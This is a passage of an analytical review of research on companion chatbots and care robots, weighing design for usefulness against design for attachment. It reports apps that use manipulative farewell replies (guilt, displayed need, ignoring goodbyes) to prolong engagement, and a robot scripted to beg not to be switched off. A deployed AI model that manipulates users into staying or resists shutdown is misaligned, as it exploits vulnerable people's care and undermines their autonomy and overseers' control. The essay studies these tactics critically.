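Unlike a Tamagotchi, a companion chatbot can care for the user and be cared for at the same time. Human couples often swap these roles, which is probably why the combination seems natural. But a tired husband needs rest whether or not his wife is about to leave. If a chatbot shows need mainly when the user is leaving, the display most likely serves to keep the user there. Dautenhahn treated caring for a machine and receiving help from one as alternative designs, whereas De Freitas argues that combining them makes the machine especially hard to leave.

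This is in tension with Shu and colleagues' account. They define attachment to AI as a one-way bond and note that a chatbot such as Replika offers support in return for very little effort or sacrifice, while people in human relationships weigh what they give against what they get. When a chatbot displays need, users have to give more. Both accounts can be true of one product if users can easily get support from it but find it hard to leave.

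De Freitas overstates his case when he writes that AI companions "uniquely" elicit caregiving alongside attachment. In his own comparison, pets and people elicit care too, and toy makers have sold machines that do so since the 1990s. Chatbots add an appeal worded for the moment when the user tries to leave.

### Three replies to a goodnight

Suppose a woman called Ruth lives alone and talks to a companion chatbot most evenings. Tonight she has told it about an argument with her manager, and at eleven she types that she is going to bed.

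The chatbot might reply, "Goodnight. Sleep well." Ruth may well be attached to the chatbot because it calmed her down over the previous hour, but this reply barely activates either system. It offers her no further comfort and gives her nobody to look after, so she puts the phone down.

It might instead say, "Goodnight, Ruth. That sounded like a hard day. I'm here tomorrow if you want to talk about how it went." This engages attachment by reminding her of the comfort she has had and letting her know that more will be available. It may bring her back tomorrow, but it shouldn't make leaving tonight harder. In theory it should make leaving easier, since people who feel sure of their support find it easier to do other things. Saying "I'll miss you" would also be affectionate, but it would make leaving harder because it tells Ruth that her absence will hurt.

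A third reply might be, "Oh, you're going already? I hate it when it goes quiet." This gives Ruth someone to look after. She knows it is software, as did the woman who shut the bathroom door to keep her LOVOT dry, but she still types that she will be back tomorrow and that it shouldn't be sad. The reply also appeals to her attachment, because a companion that is upset with her may be less warm next time, and she would like to put that right before she sleeps. Ten minutes later she is still typing, now about the chatbot's mood instead of her manager.

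The same words would probably have less of this effect on a man who installed the app that afternoon. He hasn't had much comfort from it that he could lose, and he may find the line funny or irritating, or even stay to argue. So a user who keeps talking after saying goodbye may not be doing so out of care for the chatbot.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found manipulative replies to 37% of farewells on popular companion apps. Their experiments traced the extra engagement these replies produced to anger and curiosity, neither of which is a caregiving motive. Some of the tactics they counted, such as offering to show the user a selfie, display no need. However, they drew their participants from the general public, so most presumably had no bond with the chatbot. A wish to care for the chatbot could still keep attached users like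 Ruth engaged, but these results are not evidence that it does.

De Freitas proposes two tests in the later paper. In the first, researchers would strengthen some people's attachment to a chatbot, perhaps through personalisation or repeated conversations, and then see whether its distress at a goodbye keeps them talking longer than it keeps others. This goes further than the claim that leaving is hard for two reasons. If the effects of those reasons simply added up, a hurt reply would keep Ruth talking for about the same extra time as the man with the new app. De Freitas expects the extra time to be longer for Ruth, because she has more at stake when the chatbot seems distressed.

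His other proposed test concerns why some chatbot users see less of other people. The usual explanations are that they have had enough socialising or that they avoid people because people are unpredictable. De Freitas suggests that they may have redirected their care to the chatbot. If so, feeling responsible for the chatbot, or guilty about leaving it, should help explain why heavier users see less of other people, even after researchers control for how much comfort those users seek from it. This would come close to testing Dautenhahn's worry about emotional resources. De Freitas reports no results for either prediction.

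He thinks adolescents may be especially vulnerable, and so may older people who have lost relatives or pets and have fewer others to care for. The older group complicates his theory, because a widower with nobody to look after may respond strongly to displayed need without diverting care from anyone else.

### What would count as attachment

De Freitas says that users of AI companions show all four established markers of attachment: they try to stay close to the companion, suffer when separated from it, use it as a "safe haven" when distressed, and use it as a "secure base" from which to get on with their lives. The evidence for these markers is uneven.

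As evidence of closeness, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users, who talked to the app daily. Some kept it open while they worked, and others routinely used it at lunch or bedtime. People also read the news this way, so these habits alone don't show closeness. He also cites a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. The survey is stronger evidence than routine use, but a person can feel close to someone without turning to them in a crisis.

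Some researchers apply a stricter test, described by Shu and colleagues, under which a person is attached to an AI if they seek it out when upset, show significant distress when separated from it, and consistently get safety or comfort from it. Others have borrowed looser definitions from work on possessions and pets, under which attachment may mean that the AI supports someone's self-image or stands in for human company. In one study that used a looser definition, nursing-home residents became about as attached to Sony's robotic dog Aibo as to a living dog. Whether people count as attached to AI therefore depends partly on the definition a researcher uses.

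The evidence on separation is better. In another survey that De Freitas cites, Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, and only the loss of a pet ranked higher. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed than by losing other technologies. This difference matters because customers may be disappointed by a worse product but do not usually mourn it. Still, these users were predicting their feelings. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of people whose companions had changed or disappeared, and found accounts of grief that resembled the end of a human relationship. The review calls this resemblance descriptive and says the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder. Because it selected studies of loss, it also can't show how many users would react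 this way.

Lakhan (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, suggests an experiment to distinguish a bond from reliance on a service. Researchers would compare a familiar persona with an unfamiliar assistant that is equally capable and has the same information about the user. A user who had lost only practical help should be content with the replacement, but one who had lost a companion might not be. Lakhan warns that ordinary familiarity could also produce some of this difference, so the experiment alone would not show that anything was wrong.

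Comfort counts as a safe haven if people turn to the chatbot because they are distressed, and users commonly report that they do. The secure base is the hardest marker to establish. It would require evidence that the relationship helps users explore, pursue goals and act independently, and De Freitas calls the existing evidence for it the most tentative of the four. Yet this marker is the closest to what a companion designed for usefulness is meant to provide. A chatbot could soothe its users every night and distress them whenever it went offline without helping them in any other part of their lives.

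Many measures miss these distinctions. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 active users to study how attachment style and age shape intimacy with AI companions. Attachment style is how a person generally approaches close relationships, so an anxious style is not evidence of a bond with a chatbot, and a secure person may form one. A newer questionnaire, the AI Attachment Scale, measures the bond more directly. According to Lakhan, its 15 items cover emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral or respectful regard for the AI. In the studies behind the scale, loneliness was associated with using AI in place of people but not with overall attachment.

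None of those dimensions captures caregiving. Moral regard comes closest, but someone can think it wrong to insult a chatbot without feeling any duty to console it. Unless researchers ask users separately whether they feel responsible for the chatbot, they will struggle to distinguish cases like Ruth's second and third goodnights.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that researchers measured dependence with scales they had adapted from those for social media, smartphone or internet addiction, or had made up themselves, and that some of these may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. A student who panics when ChatGPT is down before a deadline may not be emotionally attached to it. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China for *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*. Their six indicators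 of problematic dependence included impaired control, less offline communication and a sense that the AI understands the user. Feeling understood benefits many people, so counting it as a symptom makes a contented user look a little more dependent. Some definitions merge dependence with attachment. One study covered by *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, another scoping review, defines addiction to generative AI partly as "excessive attachment".

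Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reserves "dependence" for impaired control or harm to a person's functioning, and treats closeness, comfort and frequent use separately. Of the 51 peer-reviewed works in the review, 22 offered first-hand evidence on how people's engagement relates to their lives. Yan rated 16 of these as weak evidence of causation and six as moderate, and found that none supported a firm causal account. Most showed only that people with higher scores were also lonelier, more anxious or more depressed at the time, which would also be true if lonely people sought out chatbots. Yan selected and rated the works alone and did not keep full search records, so another reviewer might have assembled a somewhat different set, though that would not affect the distinction between a bond and a disorder.

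Others think the term "addiction" fits. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, distinguish escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". Only the second is mainly about a relationship. If people can lose control of their use while seeking answers to questions, then compulsive use doesn't require attachment, and a chatbot that displays no need could still lead to it.

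Lakhan would look at whether people can adjust their use when it conflicts with something they care about, and would measure any harm separately. If a scale defines dysregulation by lost sleep, then dysregulated users will sleep badly by definition. Under Lakhan's approach, Ruth's ten extra minutes are very weak evidence of a problem. If she stays up most nights although she wants to sleep, and becomes markedly distressed when she tries to stop, a clinician should ask what the chatbot gives her and what else has changed in her life, though Lakhan would still not call that pattern a diagnosis.

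## What surveys and interviews show

### What people say they want from a robot

Two years before Dautenhahn published her distinction, she, Woods and colleagues asked 28 adults what sort of robot they would want at home (*What is a Robot Companion*, 2005). The participants all worked or studied at the University of Hertfordshire. Half had a technical background, and none was over 55. They first met a PeopleBot, a human-sized, mechanical-looking robot, in a simulated living room. They then filled in a questionnaire that listed possible roles for a future robot companion and let them choose more than one.

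Most participants wanted an assistant (79%) or a machine or appliance (71%), and 46% wanted a servant. At most five people (fewer than 18%) wanted a friend, and at most five wanted a "mate". Some of the younger participants liked the idea of a robot friend, but none of the older ones did. All but one person wanted the robot to be able to vacuum, and only three wanted it to look after their children.

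The answers also relate to the other half of Dautenhahn's definition, that a companion robot should behave acceptably. Most participants (86%) wanted it to be highly considerate, and 71% wanted it to communicate in a humanlike way, though only 29% wanted it to look human. While 37% would have liked the robot to find out whether they needed help, 41% preferred it to wait quietly. The researchers suggested that designers could learn from butlers, who have to know when to wait and when to speak.

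This modestly supports building helpers rather than friends. The participants were volunteers from one university, and fewer than 40% liked the idea of having any robot companion, while 82% liked the idea of computing technology in the home. No robot on the market at the time could act as a friend, so those who rejected one could only imagine it. The questionnaire also left out the role of something that needs looking after, like Kismet or a Tamagotchi. People who didn't want a robotic friend might have rejected a robot in that role even more firmly.

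### What residents, carers and nurses want

Interviews that Dautenhahn and colleagues reported in 2015 produced different results. Residents and staff of a UK care home had watched a play about a household that gets a companion robot. Three months later, one of the researchers interviewed three residents, all with learning or physical disabilities, and three experienced nurses, for 15 to 20 minutes each.

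One resident said psychological care was the most important thing the robot could give her. She wanted it to "make me feel lovely in myself" and to dance with her. The other two residents asked for practical help, such as tidying a room or combing their hair. All three nurses thought robots could help with both kinds of care, and said they would really value one that could hold a conversation with residents. They did not get this idea from the play, because its robot never spoke. They still preferred human colleagues.

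The six interviews were short and recorded only in the interviewer's notes, so they cannot overturn the survey. The survey, however, covered only 28 university volunteers and cannot establish what care-home residents want. The two sets of answers are compatible, since the respondents live in different circumstances. Someone with a job and colleagues will probably ask for help with cleaning the carpet, while a resident who has few people to talk to and whose room someone else cleans may well ask for company. Dautenhahn and her colleagues also cite focus groups with 41 older people and 72 professional and family carers in three European countries, who named relationships alongside mobility and self-care as the hardest parts of living independently.

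The interviews are evidence against a simple preference for usefulness only if "useful" means "practical". No answer in the paper describes a robot that somebody would have to comfort.

More recent research with a wider range of people found similarly mixed views. *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care* (Harmsen, Adam and colleagues, 2026) reports focus groups and interviews in the Netherlands with four people with dementia, seven people with intellectual disabilities, 14 family carers and 32 care professionals. The researchers asked about a planned robot that would detect a person's emotional state and decide for itself how to help. Participants generally liked the idea that it could give people in care company and a more structured day, but they worried that it would be unreliable and replace "warm" human care.

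Only the people with dementia or intellectual disabilities asked for help with household tasks, and only the professionals asked for help with administration. Participants in the dementia groups wanted the robot to have arms so that the user could hold its hands, while those in the intellectual disability groups wanted nonjudgmental support. These differences don't fit the idea that patients want affection and staff want efficiency. Some of the professionals came from the advisory panel of SARA Robotics, a company that develops care robots, and may have viewed such robots more favorably than their colleagues did.

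Age doesn't predict preferences in any simple way either. Tewari and Lindgren (2022), in *Expecting, understanding, relating, and interacting*, showed 20 adults recordings of a person and a small humanoid robot whose conversations went wrong in various ways. Older and middle-aged viewers stressed empathy and social norms, while younger ones noticed functional matters such as gaze and response time. In the Hertfordshire survey, only younger people had been open to a robot as a friend. These findings are compatible, because a person can want a robot to be kind and well-mannered without wanting its friendship. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *User Needs and Preferences for Multimodal Interaction in Social Robots*, asked 199 people in China how they would like to communicate with a robot that supports people in later life. Respondents liked speech and visual interaction most and were less enthusiastic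 about interaction based on emotion. But nearly nine in ten were between 45 and 64, so most were guessing what they would want when they were older.

Much of this evidence consists of guesses of that kind. None of the eleven people with dementia or intellectual disabilities in the Dutch study had experience with robots, and the robot under discussion did not yet exist. A woman who asks for a chatty robot can report that she is lonely now, but not whether she would still enjoy its company after a year or how she would feel if the home sent it back. Stated preferences are good evidence of what people lack but weak evidence about attachment, which takes time to form and which few people seek.

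### How many people use chatbots for company

In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support and 4% said they used them for companionship (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five said they got emotional support from chatbots.

*About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reported Pew's findings that 12% of American teenagers used AI for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. In a nationally representative survey from 2025, roughly three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. The two surveys asked different things. A boy who argues with an AI cartoon villain has used an AI companion, but he may never have gone to it for comfort.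 Pew's figures are the better guide to how many people might become emotionally dependent, although people also drift into uses they didn't plan.

### Who does well and who does badly on Character.AI

Character.AI is a platform where people talk to user-created characters, including fictional heroes, therapists and romantic partners. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) reports a survey of 1,131 adults in the United States who used it. The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had all used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. A subset of 237 participants also shared their chat histories, which contained 4,664 sessions.

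The researchers measured companionship by people's main reason for using the chatbots, the words they chose to describe the relationship, and the share of their donated sessions that a language model classified as companionship. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". A survey that asked only for the main reason would therefore miss most of the people who describe their chatbot this way.

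The study measured well-being as the average of six answers about life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. On all three measures, people who used the chatbots more for companionship had lower well-being. Those who came mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on the study's scale than everyone else. This is a moderate difference, similar to the one between single people and people with partners in the same analysis, where single people scored 0.47 lower.

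Intense use in general went with higher well-being, but the intensity scale covered emotional connection to the chatbots as well as time spent. According to Stanford University's (2026) account of the study, people who felt pride in their use or found it meaningful scored well. A scale that partly measures how pleased people are with their chatbot will tend to pick out people who are pleased with things in general. The researchers found no association between intensity and well-being among those who donated their chats.

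Between people, self-disclosure usually goes with closeness and better well-being. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts and feelings with chatbots. Among those who used chatbots mainly for companionship, people more willing to confide had clearly lower well-being, while among everyone else they had very slightly higher well-being. This difference depends on about 130 people, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship users by how people described the relationship themselves.

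The donated chats suggest one reason for it. When people revealed sensitive things, the topics included emotional distress (61%), suicidal thoughts (18%) and substance use (17.5%). One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent". People in that much pain have more to confide and would report lower well-being whether or not the chatbot helped them. The result is still a warning to designers, because a companion that invites confidences will disproportionately receive them from people in trouble, for whom a bad reply matters most.

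### Thin social networks

The same survey asked how many relatives and friends each person could talk to about private matters. People with fewer were somewhat more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and were more willing to confide in them. They also scored much lower on well-being, partly because three of the six well-being questions are about relationships.

Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship use narrowed the gap between people with small and large networks, as it should have if chatbots made up for missing friends. Their data fitted a model without this effect about six and a half times better than a model with it. This is evidence against companion chatbots filling that role as people now use them on this platform, but it doesn't show that they make isolated people worse off.

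Stanford University's published summary says that intense use among people with smaller networks was associated with poor well-being, most strongly when companionship was the main motive. The regression for use in general found the opposite. Intense use was associated with higher well-being for people with average networks (a coefficient of 0.25), and the association was stronger for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller (about 0.36) and weaker for those whose networks were one standard deviation larger (0.14). The researchers think this may suggest that heavy use weakens the benefits of having friends, but it could equally suggest that heavy use helps people with few friends the most. Liu and colleagues cite a large study of Japanese adults with a similar result, in which the positive link between companion use and well-being was strongest among the loneliest.

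The study cannot show which of these readings is right, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because everyone answered only once. A miserable widower who talks to a chatbot every evening looks the same in the data whether the chatbot made him miserable, his misery led him to the chatbot, or his wife's death caused both. The researchers also did not draw a random sample of everyone who had ever tried the app. A woman who used a character to get through one bad fortnight and then deleted it could not have taken part, and neither could a man who found the experience upsetting and left after a day. Leaving out such people could make companions look either worse or better than they are.

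The survey and the chat analysis also did not record whether the character displayed needs of its own, a gap that matters more for the choice between usefulness and attachment. The survey sorted people by what they wanted from a chatbot, and the chat analysis sorted sessions by topic. A user whose character wished her a good night and a user whose character begged her to stay would both count as seeking companionship. If displayed need does harm, these results average its effects with those of comfort that may be harmless.

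### Following people for a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly solves part of the problem, because researchers can see which change comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. They asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the previous four months and how emotionally isolated they had felt.

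People who felt more isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more at the next, and those who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated later. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk called the effect of chatbot use on later isolation small and said the effect in the other direction was of similar size. If you learned that a friend had started talking to a chatbot more often, it would only slightly improve your guess about how isolated she will feel in four months.

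The evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. When the researchers replaced the single question about isolation with a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes this to social connection being a stable part of how people see themselves, which a chatbot is unlikely to change much within months. That is plausible, but the effect appeared on one question and disappeared on a better scale, so it deserves some suspicion. Folk and Dunn also describe the analysis as exploratory.

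Folk also cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral, since something else may drive both changes. He and Dunn asked about major events such as a breakup or a move, but they couldn't ask about every possible cause. They also defined social use broadly. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, it included asking for advice on life decisions as well as regular conversation and companionship, and between 26% and 30% of participants reported some such use at each survey. Because this definition combines practical help, such as advice on whether to accept a job, with companionship, the study can't show whether useful conversations and affectionate ones have different consequences. It also doesn't settle what happens to severely lonely people. Dunn calls that an urgent open question, and thinks that someone deprived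 of company might reasonably turn to a chatbot, provided it doesn't replace anything better.

The Character.AI researchers also surveyed 439 of their original 1,182 users again about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). Most of the others dropped out because they had stopped using Prolific. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used the chatbots less intensely than those who did not. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but such corrections can only partly account for differences that nobody measured.

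People who used the chatbots intensely at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship a year later, and they confided in them more. This fits Shu and colleagues' account, in which attachment grows out of repeated use that meets some need. Intense users were also more likely to still be using the platform, but people who had come for companionship were no more likely to stay than anyone else.

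People who used the chatbots more at the start tended to use them more a year later, and people who used them more at that point had lower well-being. This indirect link was between 0.02 and 0.03 of a standard deviation. Use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. A drop of 0.02 standard deviations would move a person from the exact middle for well-being to just above the 49th percentile.

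The follow-up comes closer than any other survey to testing Dautenhahn's worry that people give machines what they would otherwise give each other. Heavier chatbot users reported less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues call this displacement, and they point out that friends and relatives also lose company when someone withdraws. But they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside the questions on current chatbot use. Without an earlier measurement, they cannot tell whether people saw less of others because of the chatbot or started using it after they had already lost company.

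## What controlled experiments show

Surveys can't easily separate a companion's effects on people from the effects of whatever led them to use it. Experiments can, by randomly assigning people to different machines. But people told to talk to a chatbot may respond differently from people who sought one out, and most of these experiments last between ten minutes and a month. Each also bears on only one or two premises of the argument against machines that seek friendship.

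### A robot that asks to stay on

Premise 2 is that a machine's show of need leads people to care for it. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested something close to this in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, with 85 people, nearly all of them students. Each person spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, first planning a week's activities with it and then answering its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta.

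The robot was sociable with some participants, joking that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself and saying it was looking forward to its birthday. With others, it politely recorded each answer and moved on. An experimenter in another room chose its lines in both cases. At the end, a voice over a loudspeaker told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot then cried "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

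When the robot objected to being switched off, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with one of 42 when it kept quiet. The sociable chat beforehand made no significant difference to this choice. Some of those who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or that it did not want to be switched off, as premise 2 predicts. Others were curious or surprised, worried about doing something wrong, or said that they had the choice. So fewer than 30% of those who heard the objection left the robot on out of something like care.

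Even people who switched off the objecting robot hesitated first, for about 10 seconds on average, compared with under 5 when it was silent. They hesitated longest when the robot had been businesslike before it begged, averaging 14 seconds, compared with 6 when it had been sociable. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had already formed. Times in the group that averaged 14 seconds varied so much that a few very slow participants could account for much of that average.

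A show of need can apparently work without attachment, since these people had known the robot for only ten minutes and half of them had met only its dull version. The experiment doesn't support De Freitas's prediction that need and attachment reinforce each other, but it was a weak test. Ten minutes of jokes hardly create a bond, and with only 14 people leaving the robot on, the experiment could easily have missed a combined effect. Even when the robot begged them not to, 70% of people switched it off, most after a delay of only a few seconds, though a companion app can repeat its plea every night.

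### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

To find out how often companion apps try something similar, De Freitas and colleagues had a GPT model play the user. After four exchanges with the companion, the model sent a randomly chosen farewell. The researchers collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each of six apps. Two people sorted the replies by hand and identified six kinds of manipulative tactic, including implying that the user is hurting the chatbot by leaving, pressing the user with questions, and carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

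According to De Freitas, five of the six apps used such tactics. The sixth did not, which shows that a companion app can be built without them. Only some of the tactics display need, so the overall rate of 37% overstates how often the apps put users in the caretaker's position. The simulated users were also new to the apps, so the audit could not show whether apps use these tactics more or less with someone who has talked to them for a year.

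The team then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, who received either a manipulative or a neutral reply to their farewell. The most effective manipulative tactic increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That multiple is large partly because people who get a neutral reply usually do very little afterwards, so it need not mean a long conversation. Anger and curiosity drove the effect, not enjoyment.

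In a final experiment, the same tactics made people feel manipulated. They said they would be more likely to stop using the app and to criticize it, and needy or coercive replies produced the worst reactions. A product team would therefore keep the needy goodbye if it counted messages but remove it if it asked customers for their opinion. However, stated intentions only weakly predict what attached users do. Someone who feels responsible for the chatbot (the caregiving explanation) might resent the reply but keep using the app, even though the same reply could lead a new user to delete the app.

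Both sets of experiments support a modest form of premise 2. A machine that displays need can change what people do, at least briefly, even when they have no history with it. Neither set shows that people end up worse off, which takes longer to measure.

### Paro with its power on and off

Trials of the robotic seal Paro measure benefit in people who count as vulnerable under premise 5. In a large cluster-randomised trial in Australia, Wendy Moyle and colleagues assigned whole care homes to one of three arms. Randomising by home makes sense because residents who share a lounge would otherwise share the seal. Residents with dementia in one arm had sessions with the working robot, those in another had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, effectively a plush toy, and those in the third had their usual care.

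The switched-off seal is a good control because it has the same fur, weight and baby's face as a working Paro, so any difference in their effects should come from movement, sound and response. The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of displayed need, because even an inert baby seal invites cuddling and a working Paro does more than seem to want attention.

*Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a systematic review, describes 15-minute sessions on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. Afterwards, armband data showed greater reductions with Paro in daytime steps, night-time steps and daytime physical activity. The daytime analysis covered 175 residents and the night-time analysis 280. Fewer steps at night probably mean less restless wandering. Less movement by day could mean that agitated residents had calmed down, or that residents who already moved too little were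 now sitting with a robot on their laps. Activity data can't show which explanation is right, so these results are evidence that the working seal affected residents but only ambiguous evidence that it helped them.

Other studies looked at how people felt. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of assistive devices, found seven Paro studies with significant effects on well-being. Three of these found stable or better quality of life, three found better mood, and two found less loneliness. The effects on quality of life seemed to take seven to ten weeks to develop. Two other studies found evidence that residents needed less medication for symptoms such as anxiety. But counting studies with significant effects gives little indication of how large the effects were, and the evidence on loneliness conflicts. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a paper that De Freitas co-wrote,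 cites a meta-analysis in which robot pets did not significantly reduce loneliness.

*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people with dementia*, a scoping review, describes a ten-week Paro programme in which residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited more. The researchers who ran the programme recommended limiting Paro to people with low to moderate agitation. The result is some evidence against the idea that such robots comfort people only because they can no longer tell what the robots are, since more confused residents should then have benefited more. But severe dementia also makes it harder to engage with anything, so the result doesn't rule out some role for confusion.

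For premise 6, the Paro evidence supports judging a machine by its effects, since some residents seem better off with a robot that does no chores and appears to want affection. None of these trials compared Paro with a robot that offered equally good company without appearing to want anything, though that comparison would be the most relevant to Dautenhahn's distinction.

### Fifteen minutes and a month

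Chatbots make that comparison easier, because a researcher can change a companion's manner by rewriting its instructions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026) includes several experiments of this kind. Talking to a companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger did, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant.

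Another experiment in the series clarifies the last of those comparisons, which looks bad for usefulness. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers varied how the chatbot behaved. A useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness. One that was helpful but not empathetic reduced it a little, and one that was helpful, empathetic, friendly and upbeat reduced it most. None of those four qualities requires the machine to have needs. A chatbot can respond attentively to a person's bad day without claiming to have bad days itself, so Dautenhahn's assistant could in principle provide all of this relief, if "useful" includes meeting emotional needs.

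The benefit recurred when people talked for 15 minutes a day for a week. One participant wrote that it felt "really amazing to have someone (or something, I guess) listen". But people can feel less lonely at the end of a pleasant conversation without being less lonely in general, and longer trials have been less encouraging.

*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* reports a controlled experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a peer and by about 2% among those with the chatbot, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Daily journaling did as well as the chatbot. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at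 easing loneliness* (2026) makes the stronger claim that only the students who texted a person became less lonely.

De Freitas points out that the student pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. A peer on the same campus can also become a friend and introduce the student to others. These are fair objections to treating the trial as a comparison of human and chatbot conversation alone. They matter less to a student deciding how to spend ten minutes, since the chance of making a friend is one of the benefits of texting a person.

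Li's own explanation bears on premise 4, that the machine cannot return what it receives. With a chatbot, she said, "you never have the chance to give something back". Her complaint is that people get a lot from chatbots and have nobody to give to, which is almost the opposite of the usual complaint that people give to machines and get nothing. If she is right, a companion that asked for help might reduce loneliness more than one that only listened, because it would let the user feel needed. It would also be the design that Dautenhahn worried about. The student trial didn't include such a chatbot, so this remains a guess, but supporters of usefulness should take it seriously. They could answer that a good assistant would direct the wish to give towards somebody who can benefit, for instance by suggesting that the user check on a friend.

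De Freitas describes a 21-day trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games in 183 people. The chatbot was more habit-forming, but it had no significant effect on users' loneliness, social health or relationships compared with the games. Users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike did report larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. Word games are a good control because they also take a few minutes a day and people come back to them.

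The largest trial points to harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. People in the first group enjoyed the conversations, which nevertheless left them lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood. They also ate more dinners alone and, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, spent less time each week with friends and family in person.

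The dinners are the best evidence so far for premise 3, at least the part about time, because the trial, unlike the surveys, assigned people to groups at random. The direction of the effect also agrees with Folk and Dunn's 12-month survey, in which chatbot use predicted slightly more emotional isolation later. But the trial doesn't show that people ran out of care. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, making someone slightly less inclined to go out or call a friend. On that account, the person spends the evening going over an argument, without giving the machine any affection.

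This result is easy to overstate. According to the team's plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was about 0.06 of a standard deviation, so a statistically clear result in a sample this large may still be small. Being told to have a personal conversation every day may also feel like a chore or lead people to dwell on their loneliness. The trial is evidence against prescribing AI conversation to the general public as a cure for loneliness, but it does not show whether a different design would have avoided the harm, because the researchers did not vary how the chatbots behaved.

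Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Older people living alone may well benefit more than the average French adult. But without a comparison group, a drop in loneliness over time is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, since the students who wrote one sentence a day also became about 2% less lonely.

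### Whether impersonal conversation causes less dependence

If designing AI for usefulness rather than attachment protects users, people who use a chatbot for impersonal tasks should become less dependent on it than people who tell it about their lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this directly. The four-week study, by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, covered 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use.

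None of these conditions had a statistically significant effect. Non-personal conversation did not lead to measurably less dependence than personal conversation, and a livelier voice did not measurably increase dependence. The assignments did change how both the participants and the chatbot talked, so the result isn't simply due to participants ignoring their instructions.

The March 2025 version of the paper on this trial reported that personal conversation slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower emotional dependence compared with open-ended conversation. It also reported that non-personal conversation was associated with greater dependence among heavy users. These findings would have seriously weakened the case for designing for usefulness. But the revised paper no longer claims that the experimental conditions had effects, so the earlier pattern is not reliable evidence for either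 side.

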